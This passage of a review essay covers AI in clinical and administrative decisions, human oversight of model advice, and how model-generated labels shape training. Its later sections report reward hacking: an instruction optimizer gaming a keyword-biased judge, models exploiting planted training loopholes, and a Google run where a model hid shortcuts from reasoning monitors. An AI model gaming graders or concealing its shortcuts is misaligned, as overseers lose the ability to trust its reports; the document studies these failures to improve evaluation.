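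This result differs from the tax results partly because the reference answers came from different sources. In the tax tests, the hand-translated law also produced the reference answers, so the rule could not be wrong. Here the reference was human judgment, which the rule matched poorly. That judgment doesn't show which patients would have survived surgery, so GPT-4o may have matched the team's habits rather than the true risk.

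Extraction was also less reliable on these real hospital files than on invented notes. When scanning software garbled a tick box so that both "yes" and "no" looked marked, all 12 extraction models reported that the patient had the condition. The models found high blood pressure in 208 patients, but people checking the files found it in 170. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* notes that earlier studies of risk scores mostly used invented notes or short case reports, so their extraction figures may be too optimistic.

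Missing facts also cause errors. In Vera Zúñiga's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted facts for six risk scores from 1,200 invented emergency cases, and a simulated doctor answered questions about facts missing from the notes. Treating missing facts as normal instead of asking lowered accuracy from 99.4 to 91.2 per cent and put 8.5 per cent of patients in a risk category that was too low. Among 584 published case reports, only 52 per cent contained enough facts to settle the category, and for the HEART score only 13 per cent did. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, by contrast, missing information contributed to overestimates of the risk of blood clots, and a model recognised only 22 per cent of low-risk patients on one score.

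Someone also has to choose the rule. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models and people chose the medical calculator that suited a situation. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o1, was right 66 per cent of the time, while two people averaged 79.5 per cent.

### Whether the advantages last

Better reasoning has already removed much of the accuracy advantage of extraction plus a fixed rule. In the tax table, using a solver improved GPT-4o's accuracy on amounts by 72 points but GPT-5.1's by only one, though GPT-5.2 still gained 15. Models that run their own code narrow the gap further. On the test of medical calculators, Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing and running its own code, compared with 86.7 for their divided system.

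Vera Zúñiga likewise compared the divided system with Claude Opus 5.5, which could question the simulated doctor, use a calculator and decide for itself when to answer. The two were about equally accurate when the doctor's answers were reliable. On messy notes, Opus did slightly better (99.8 versus 98.6 per cent). When the doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the divided system did better (87.0 versus 83.5 per cent), and it never answered before it had enough facts to determine the category. Opus is a much stronger model than Haiku, so the comparison suggests that dividing the work lets a cheaper model perform about as well as a stronger one, but not that it would make Opus more accurate.

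Extraction plus a fixed rule is easier to audit than a direct verdict, even when it is no more accurate. Jurayj and colleagues argue that a solver's record shows the steps that produced its answer, whereas a model's written reasoning may not. A model that writes its own code also leaves a record, but it may write a different program for each patient, so an auditor checking 10,000 patients could have 10,000 programs to inspect instead of one.

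A separate record of each condition also helps people who want to challenge a decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a benefits claim in which a model finds strong evidence that the applicant is unemployed and weak evidence of a regular income. If the system tests each legal condition separately, the applicant can dispute the finding about income without guessing why the claim failed.

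A fixed rule also stays the same until someone changes it. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on insurance questions rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent between March and April 2026 under the same model name and prompt. An insurer that had tested the model in March would not have known about the change. The three work for a company that sells a rule engine, so they have an interest in stressing this risk. Their engine's perfect score on their own 225 scenarios is weak evidence of accuracy, because the engine's formal rules also defined the right answers.

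Rules that can be audited are not always audited. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the calculators behind the published medical test. One was a missing letter in "liver disease" in the code, which gave every patient with liver disease too low a score on an index of other illnesses. Once someone had read the code, adding the letter corrected all of those scores.

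## Trials of models as advisers and as sole decision-makers

Few diagnoses have a formula like the HEART score, so a doctor or a model usually has to weigh the evidence. Researchers have tested doctors without AI, doctors with a model's advice, and models alone. Few trials include all three, which limits what each trial can show.

### Wrong advice to trained doctors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to check their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers offered half the doctors error-free recommendations and planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered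 to the other half.

Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with the set containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set.

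These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If the groups did equally well on the sound half, and the cases were equally hard, doctors offered wrong advice would have been right about 62 per cent of the time, a drop of 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

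### What counts as automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to automation. A confident colleague or a faulty textbook might mislead a doctor just as often. The trial offered AI advice to both groups, so its result fits either explanation.

To separate the effect of wrong information from the effect of the AI label, a trial would give another group the same wrong text attributed to a human colleague, and a further group no advice. Suppose doctors are right 75 per cent of the time without advice and 62 per cent of the time with wrong advice from an AI. If they are right 64 per cent of the time when the advice is attributed to a colleague, the wrong information accounts for 11 of the 13 points lost and the AI label for two. If they are right 74 per cent of the time, believing that a machine wrote the advice accounts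 for 12 of the 13 points. The wording has to be identical because a model's fluent prose may persuade people whoever they think wrote it.

Some earlier evidence favours the critics. The students who corrected grammar labels for Berzak and colleagues did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, and they still missed errors. The reason doctors trust a recommendation also affects the remedy, because teaching them that machines make mistakes would help little if they trust any recommendation that is well written.

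The trial also cannot measure over-reliance in the strict sense, because it had no unassisted group. If these doctors would have been right 75 per cent of the time without advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 13 points. If they would have been right 60 per cent of the time, wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, and the gap between the groups reflects how much good advice helped. Even in the first case, advice would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 54 per cent of the time.

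Rodman and Zwaan argue in a separate 2026 article, summarised in *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, that evaluations should test whether a doctor and model together do better than human reasoning alone. That would supply the missing baseline, but a pair can do better than human reasoning alone and still do worse than the model on its own.

### Warning signals

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They offered ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases to 72 doctors with AI training, and planted errors in the advice on three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations, and a rating of the advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three models from different families.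 Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear from the trial which one helped. A single benchmark figure can make a doctor warier in general, but only the traffic light indicates which of the six recommendations to doubt. Some doctors may simply have followed it. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, by contrast, showing raters the model's own confidence did not prevent over-reliance.

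The planted errors probably made the traffic light look more effective than it is. Three independent models can easily spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted into a fourth model's answer. But when a model makes a mistake itself, the others often make the same one, so the light would be green despite the error. Kohli found this kind of overlap among nine judges, which were equivalent to about two independent votes. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a better test.

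### Doctor first, model first, or no doctor

A trial in the United States came closer to including all three arrangements. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. In one group, doctors saw the model's opinion before answering. In the other, they answered first, pasted their answer into the system, read the model's opinion and could then revise. The system could also show both groups where doctor and model agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

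| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor, then the model as second opinion | 82% |
| Model as first opinion, then the doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent for the model alone, close to its median of 89.5. Each score is the percentage earned of 19 available points, which cover plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and next steps, so 87 per cent does not mean that the model diagnosed 87 per cent of patients correctly.

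Both forms of assistance were significantly better than conventional resources. Neither differed significantly from the model alone, but this is weak evidence that they performed equally well, because the model's score came from only 30 answers. The 75 per cent score came from the second-opinion group's first answers. These doctors got a second look at each case as well as the model's opinion, so the second look may explain some of their seven-point gain.

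The second opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, so the average improvement of seven points includes some patients for whom the advice made the answer worse. On the same decisions, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. Anchoring on a model that scores higher than the doctor raises the doctor's average, but the doctor's answer is then no longer an independent check on the model. The advice to collect a human label before showing the model's is meant to preserve that check.

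The model also anchored on the doctor's answer, even though it was instructed to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of cases when it was given the doctor's answer, and in 3 per cent when it was not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the model on the patient's notes alone and compare the answers afterwards.

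An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the same cases and scoring with an ordinary chatbot. Access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' scores, although the model alone had a median score of 92 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to how their system organised the collaboration. Their doctors were also more used to AI, with only 8 per cent never having tried a generative model, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

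### The case for letting the model decide

In October 2026, Microsoft published the strongest results so far for a model working alone in *Science*, and announced them under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. In its system, MAI-DxO, language models play a panel of doctors who decide together what to ask a patient and which tests to order. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI receives all the symptoms and results at once, whereas this system starts with little information and revises its hypotheses as answers arrive. This is much harder than labelling a finished report.

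The table combines results from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) with figures for individual models from Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian article *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. The hard cases are 304 puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the others are more typical emergency cases.

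| | Hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| General physicians | 36% with reference works, 22% without | 47% |
| MAI-DxO, main result | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 with a short prompt | 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 inside MAI-DxO | almost 87% | about 85% |

Textbooks and online references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but left them 47 points behind. The result also does not depend on Microsoft's panel, since GPT-5.5 did as well on the emergency cases with a short prompt as with the panel. The panel helped most on hard cases and with weaker models, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 46 to almost 69 per cent.

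Some evidence also comes from real patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1, a model far behind current ones, gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67 per cent of emergency cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Choosing a dose is a much narrower decision than making a diagnosis, but in this trial the AI's advice affected what patients took.

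### What simulated cases leave out

The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists working alone, who in practice would refer many of the hard cases to a specialist or a team. The study therefore shows that the system outperforms a generalist working alone, but not that it outperforms a hospital. The journal cases also all involve serious or unusual illness, so a system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would do well on them but would send healthy people for needless tests.

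Simulations also provide clinical findings as text, which means someone has already examined the patient and recorded, for example, that the abdomen was tender. Everett and colleagues point out that their study did not test this work because the written cases included the findings, and that models may have an advantage on such cases because their training data contain many similar ones. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave before the results come back. None of the simulations measured whether patients recovered.

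Models that score well on final diagnoses may still do poorly earlier in a case. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, a list that guides which tests a doctor orders. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), which discusses o1, recommends using such models only to supplement physicians' judgment until prospective trials have been done.

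Google has begun testing AMIE, its medical chatbot, with real patients, as Schaekermann (2026) describes in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. AMIE took histories from 98 patients at a clinic while physicians watched every conversation. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot took histories better or worse than a physician would have.

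Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will receive ordinary care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the physicians'. The study will involve real patients instead of artificial cases, and it will keep them safe because nobody will act on the system's recommendations. For the same reason, it cannot show how acting on those recommendations would affect patients.

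### Executive decisions

Experts still outperform models by a wide margin in at least one test outside medicine. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) collected 413 European business problems from 47 professionals who had dealt with similar ones. A problem might be a staffing decision in Germany that requires consulting a works council. For each problem, the professional who wrote it also listed five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two experts then marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

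An answer counted as solving the problem if it met at least 60 per cent of the checklist and averaged at least three out of five for general quality. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9 per cent of the problems, the most of any model, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3 per cent. Human experts, who answered 33 of the problems, solved 92.4 per cent.

The 33 human answers met 95 per cent of the checklist points, compared with 62 per cent for Fable's, but the real gap is probably smaller. Problem writers had to revise each problem until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60 per cent of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average and selected problems that models find hard. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the problems and checklists, so they knew what the markers would look for. Scores for general quality were close, at 4.33 for the human answers and 4.14 for Fable's.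 A fairer comparison would use answers from other experts who had not seen the checklist.

Agreement between the two markers was also modest. When each ranked the answers to a problem, the correlation between their rankings was 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two competent executives can disagree about a staffing decision even after they have seen the result, so such decisions are harder to mark as right or wrong than diagnoses are.

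### Teams and their better member

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The main finding was that, compared with using the better of the two alone, pairing them helped when people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was.

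The losses came from decision-making tasks. On creative tasks, such as writing, pairs tended to do better than either the person or the model alone, although only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. A likely reason is that a writer can keep the good parts of a model's draft and improve the rest, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a model's diagnosis usually has to choose between the two answers.

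Most of the AI in those experiments was far weaker than current models, so the averages are out of date, but the pattern may still hold. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than medical AI alone. As models improve, they will outperform people on more decisions, and adding a person will more often make the results worse.

But in nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision on every case. DeepMind's confidence-based routing, which gave people only the doubtful sentences, was more accurate than either people or the model alone. The meta-analysis finding is therefore better evidence against having a person approve every decision than against dividing the cases between people and the model.

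### Why a veto can lower accuracy

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 75 per cent right, and their errors are independent. The model alone is right in 22.5 per cent of cases and the doctor alone in 7.5 per cent, so they disagree on 30 per cent of cases, and the model is right in three-quarters of those. If the doctor overruled the model in every disagreement, accuracy would fall from 90 to 75 per cent.

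Most doctors would be more selective. Suppose a doctor overrules half of a model's wrong diagnoses and finds the right answer in 60 per cent of those cases, but also overrules one in ten of its right diagnoses. The table shows how this changes the accuracy of the final diagnoses for three models.

| Model alone | Gained by correcting errors | Lost by overruling right answers | After the doctor's review |
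|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 points | 7 points | 72% |
| 90% | 3 points | 9 points | 84% |
| 98% | 0.6 points | 9.8 points | 88.8% |

The doctor behaves the same way in every row, but a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. The doctor would lower the accuracy of the 90 per cent model by overruling more than one in 30 of its right answers. For the 98 per cent model, the limit is about one in 160.

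Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues make this argument in a *JAMA* essay of August 2026, which Medical Economics summarises. They predict that AI could be ready to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030, and that physician oversight would then probably make its results worse. One reason they give is algorithm aversion, meaning that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians still match or beat AI on some problems, including cases with atypical features. One of the four authors runs an AI healthcare company and another has invested in OpenAI.

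Algorithm aversion and the mistake doctors made in the Pakistan trial, where they followed bad advice, are both failures to tell good advice from bad. A warning that made doctors more sceptical of all advice would lead them to follow less bad advice but also to reject more good advice.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor and the model have the same information. A doctor who notices that the patient's lips are blue, or knows that the scan belongs to someone else, can be right to overrule a model that is more accurate on average. A hospital could ask doctors who want to overrule the model to state what they know that it does not. None of these trials tested such a rule.

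### What a human decision can still provide

Accountability is another reason, besides accuracy, to have a person decide. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and a court or medical board can hold the doctor responsible for it. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" physicians' decisions, and Everett and colleagues expect the division of work to depend partly on policies about human responsibility, whatever models can do.

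Holding a doctor accountable works only if the doctor could realistically have decided otherwise. Someone who signs 200 diagnoses an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to find a mistake, but is still liable for any they miss. Society could also hold the hospital or the developer responsible for a model's decisions. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible party in advance, but a weaker reason to give a doctor a veto over every case.

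A right of appeal is better for accuracy than routine review because the reviewer sees the decisions more likely to be wrong. Suppose the 90 per cent model makes 1,000 decisions about benefits, and the reviewer corrects and spoils decisions at the same rates as the doctor in the table. Reviewing every decision would reduce the number of correct ones from 900 to 840. If only half of the 100 people with wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the others appeal, the reviewer corrects 15 decisions and spoils four or five, leaving about 910 correct. But people seldom appeal against mistakes in their favour, and a patient may not know that a diagnosis is wrong.

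People may also notice rare failures that average accuracy doesn't show, such as a model that starts giving dangerous doses after an update. One such failure could matter more than dozens of ordinary errors, so a human veto might prevent harm even if it lowers average accuracy. Google's clinic study suggests a narrower veto, with physicians stopping the system only on safety grounds set in advance. This gives them fewer opportunities to overrule correct advice.

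However, constant monitoring does not reliably catch such failures. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would have had only a 9 per cent chance of appearing among Google's 98. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human review of AI depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they often are not. Their skills may also decline, and Medical Economics reports signs of this among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's rare failures would therefore need them to keep diagnosing some patients without the model, and would need to test them with planted errors.

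## Model labels in the training and evaluation of other models

Models now produce many of the labels that developers use to train and evaluate other models, both as rewards during training and as grades afterwards. A wrong label used in training can affect more people than a model's wrong diagnosis, which harms one patient, because the label can change how the trained model answers everyone.

### From a preference label to behaviour

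Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual process. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people, then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have an annotator pick the better one. In one example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and one model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check recent sources. The annotator prefers the second answer.

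From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

chance that annotators prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead in score means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

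A preference label does not record why the annotator preferred an answer. The answer about Ramaphosa was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model could learn to score answers on any of these features. Only other pairs can separate these features, such as a short, correct answer paired with a long, wrong one.

In the last step, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Because the reward model is imperfect, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

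average reward − τ × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but it depends just as much on the labels.

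The Bradley-Terry formula for modeling preferences dates from 1952. OpenAI used human preferences to train models to write summaries in 2020 and to follow general instructions in 2022. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers soon had models choose between answers as well, an approach called AI feedback. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model picked the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Rubric graders, which score an answer against a list of criteria, came later. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use model judges to compare models, to supply rewards and to filter training data that other models have written.

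### How a rare error becomes a common behaviour

Labeling errors matter more when the labels serve as rewards, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well, including outputs that the grader scores too highly by mistake. A team that uses labels only to measure something reads each label once, so a few errors do little damage.

Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers cite a source that does not exist, and the grader wrongly scores these answers one point higher than similar answers without the invented source. It grades the other 98 per cent correctly. People who checked 500 of its grades would find about ten errors and might reasonably accept the grader.

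If developers then train the chatbot on these grades, the best strategy under the formula above multiplies the odds of an invented source by e^(1/τ).

| Strength of the penalty (τ) | Odds multiplied by | Answers with an invented source after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.8% |

With τ at 0.2, a grader misgrades about 2 per cent of answers before training and about 75 per cent afterwards, although the grader itself has not changed. The calculation assumes that training runs until it reaches the best strategy, and developers often stop sooner. But it shows why a grader's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

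The kind of error matters as much as the rate. If the grader instead gave the extra point to a random 2 per cent of answers each time it graded, the errors would make training noisier but, on average, would not push the chatbot towards any particular behaviour.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads under a common training method, in which a model answers each prompt several times and earns credit for answers that beat the group's average. The push towards the behaviour in each round is proportional to its share of the answers multiplied by its average advantage over the group. That advantage shrinks as the behaviour spreads, so the push is proportional to share × (1 − share). If the reward gap between answers with and without the behaviour stays the same relative to the spread of rewards, the push is about 13 times as strong at a share of 50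 per cent as at 2 per cent. An error can therefore look harmless in an early check and then spread quickly.

It is less clear how much of this happens in commercial models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from the stages before reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also reports that behaviour before reinforcement learning predicts behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can still change dramatically. Labels can also affect the earlier stages if developers use them to choose training examples. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, researchers planted loopholes in four training tasks and found that more capable models were better at exploiting them, so greater capability alone will not solve the problem. Apollo Research's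 *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Scores that rose for the wrong reason

The same thing happens when a program optimises a model's instructions instead of the model itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such systems on contracts and computer code. One program repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best.

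A model judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers, and it favoured certain keywords. The program detected this and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

In another case, a software bug produced a reference label that recorded a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly pointed out the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked this as a false alarm. The program then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In a one-off evaluation, the bad label would only have lowered the agent's score by one mark. These are one engineer's accounts of his own systems, so they show that such failures happen, but not how often.

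Google published a similar example from model training in its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate what happens when rewards depend on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If these figures all describe the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where rewards no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that tying rewards to the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

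A team that monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. The same could happen whether a person, a fixed rule or a model judge graded the reasoning, because training can reward the model for hiding what the grader is meant to detect. Teams therefore need at least one measure that they don't use in training.

### Mixing human and model preferences

Developers can reduce errors in the reward by having people relabel some of the pairs. In the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, researchers used the model's confidence to choose which items to give to people. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) chose items whose labels did not fit the general pattern.

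GPT-4o first picked the better answer in every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. A reward model mostly learns the patterns that recur across many pairs, so a training label that its scores contradict is suspect. The researchers automatically reversed the most strongly contradicted labels and sent the next most suspect ones to people to label. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each included several times, and the least suspect model labels, and repeated the process.

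On a dataset of chatbot answers, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 per cent when humans labelled 6 per cent of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent when humans labelled 7 per cent. Having humans label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. In a separate test on the chatbot answers, the full method reached 87.7 per cent after five rounds, compared with 75.8 per cent for a version that did not repeat the human labels or set aside doubtful model labels.

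Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' answers to those of the model before preference training.

| Labels used in training | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o's, with suspect pairs relabelled | 58.1% | 62.3% |
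| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels, some reversed by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row served as the study's human standard. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25 per cent of the labels for chatbot answers and 20 per cent of those for summaries. They regard most of these as annotators' mistakes, and the reversed labels did give better results, at least according to the model judge. No annotators took part in the experiment, and the "human" corrections came from this altered dataset. The study therefore shows that a few well-chosen labels can reproduce a standard already altered to match a reward model, which is probably easier than reproducing people's original choices.

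*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) presents HyPER, a method for choosing which preference pairs people label and which a language model labels. HyPER trains a program to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and model labels, then selects the mix with the best predicted performance. The resulting reward models did better than ones trained only on human labels or only on model labels.

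### Whose preferences people should label

Both methods are designed to produce labels that are good on average, which can leave some users badly represented. The method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose whose preferences to get right. A small model used a profile of each user to predict which of two answers that user would prefer. The researchers could replace 20 per cent of these predictions with true labels.

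Three larger models helped estimate where the small model was wrong. Suppose the small model gives a 90 per cent chance that a user prefers the first answer, while the larger models give 30 per cent on average. If that average is correct, the small model's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If the larger models had also given 90 per cent, the expected error would be 0.09, so a human label is worth about six times as much in the first case.

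The method multiplies this expected gain by two weights. The first favours a group that the developers designate, such as students who want guiding questions instead of short answers, and the second favours users whose preferences the labels currently represent worst. When the researchers doubled the first weight and left the second neutral, the designated group, a random tenth of users, received more than a third of the human labels. Its label-quality score rose by 9 to 10 points, while the average score and the scores of the worst-represented users fell. Raising the second weight recovered part of that loss.

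With both weights in use, the trained models closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap between training only on the small model's predictions and training only on true labels. The best competing method closed 50 to 59 per cent. However, in the two datasets where Ding and colleagues compared different weights after training, results for any group of users differed by at most 0.13 points. Changing the weights may therefore clearly change the labels but barely change the trained model. The preferences were synthetic, so the experiment is a better test of the method's arithmetic than of whether real users would feel well represented.

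### What a judge has to see

A better grader or a larger budget for human grading does not help if the grader lacks the information needed to detect the error. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. A model judge given only the answer flagged no error in three separate runs. It flagged the answer when it was also given the passages, one of which included a price per square foot.

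Access to the source affected accuracy more than the choice among three model judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, the judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it.

Judges that saw only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source kept 98 per cent of the recall they had with the whole source. But when judges of news summaries saw a correct reference summary beside the article, they lost 82 per cent of the precision that the article had added. There are many good ways to summarise an article, so a judge may mistake a difference from the reference for an error.

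A judge without the relevant material can make a system worse if the system acts on the judge's comments. In one test, a model had to follow instructions with specific constraints and then revise its answers.

| What the model received before revising | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| First answers, before any revision | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
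| An exact list of the constraints it had missed | 90% |

Comments from a judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage as comments from a judge that saw none of the task. Few developers would hide the entire task, but they can easily leave out the constraints if these are in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the judge receives only the user's message. Kumar and colleagues, who work for an AI company, wrote down 83 testable predictions before running their tests. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets, so the measurements are more convincing than the theory they built around them.

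A judge sometimes needs evidence that a developer could not paste into the prompt as text. If an AI agent reports that it has repaired a file, for example, the judge has to open the file or run the program to check. A survey by You and colleagues reviews judges that can do this. It reports uneven gains on benchmarks of human preference and calls for tests designed to measure how well judges gather evidence.

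### Separate criteria or one overall score

A judge can give one overall score or answer a list of narrower questions, such as whether the answer cites a source and whether the source supports the claim. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tested the second approach on 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine. Two to five people had rated the answers on 103 criteria. The researchers tried 15 open models and 523 ways of writing the prompt. With the best combination, replacing one human rater with a model maintained or improved agreement among the raters on 91 of the criteria. Because this was the best of many combinations, a team with only one model and one prompt should expect this to hold for fewer criteria. The researchers still recommend checking the model's ratings against human ones.

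Good agreement on separate criteria does not prove that scoring them separately works better than giving an overall score. Baumartz and colleagues review one study in which ChatGPT's overall essay scores did not differ significantly from people's, and another in which agreement with people fell as criteria went from yes-or-no questions to finer scales. A fair comparison would have the same judge grade the same answers both ways and measure which grades are closer to those of experts.

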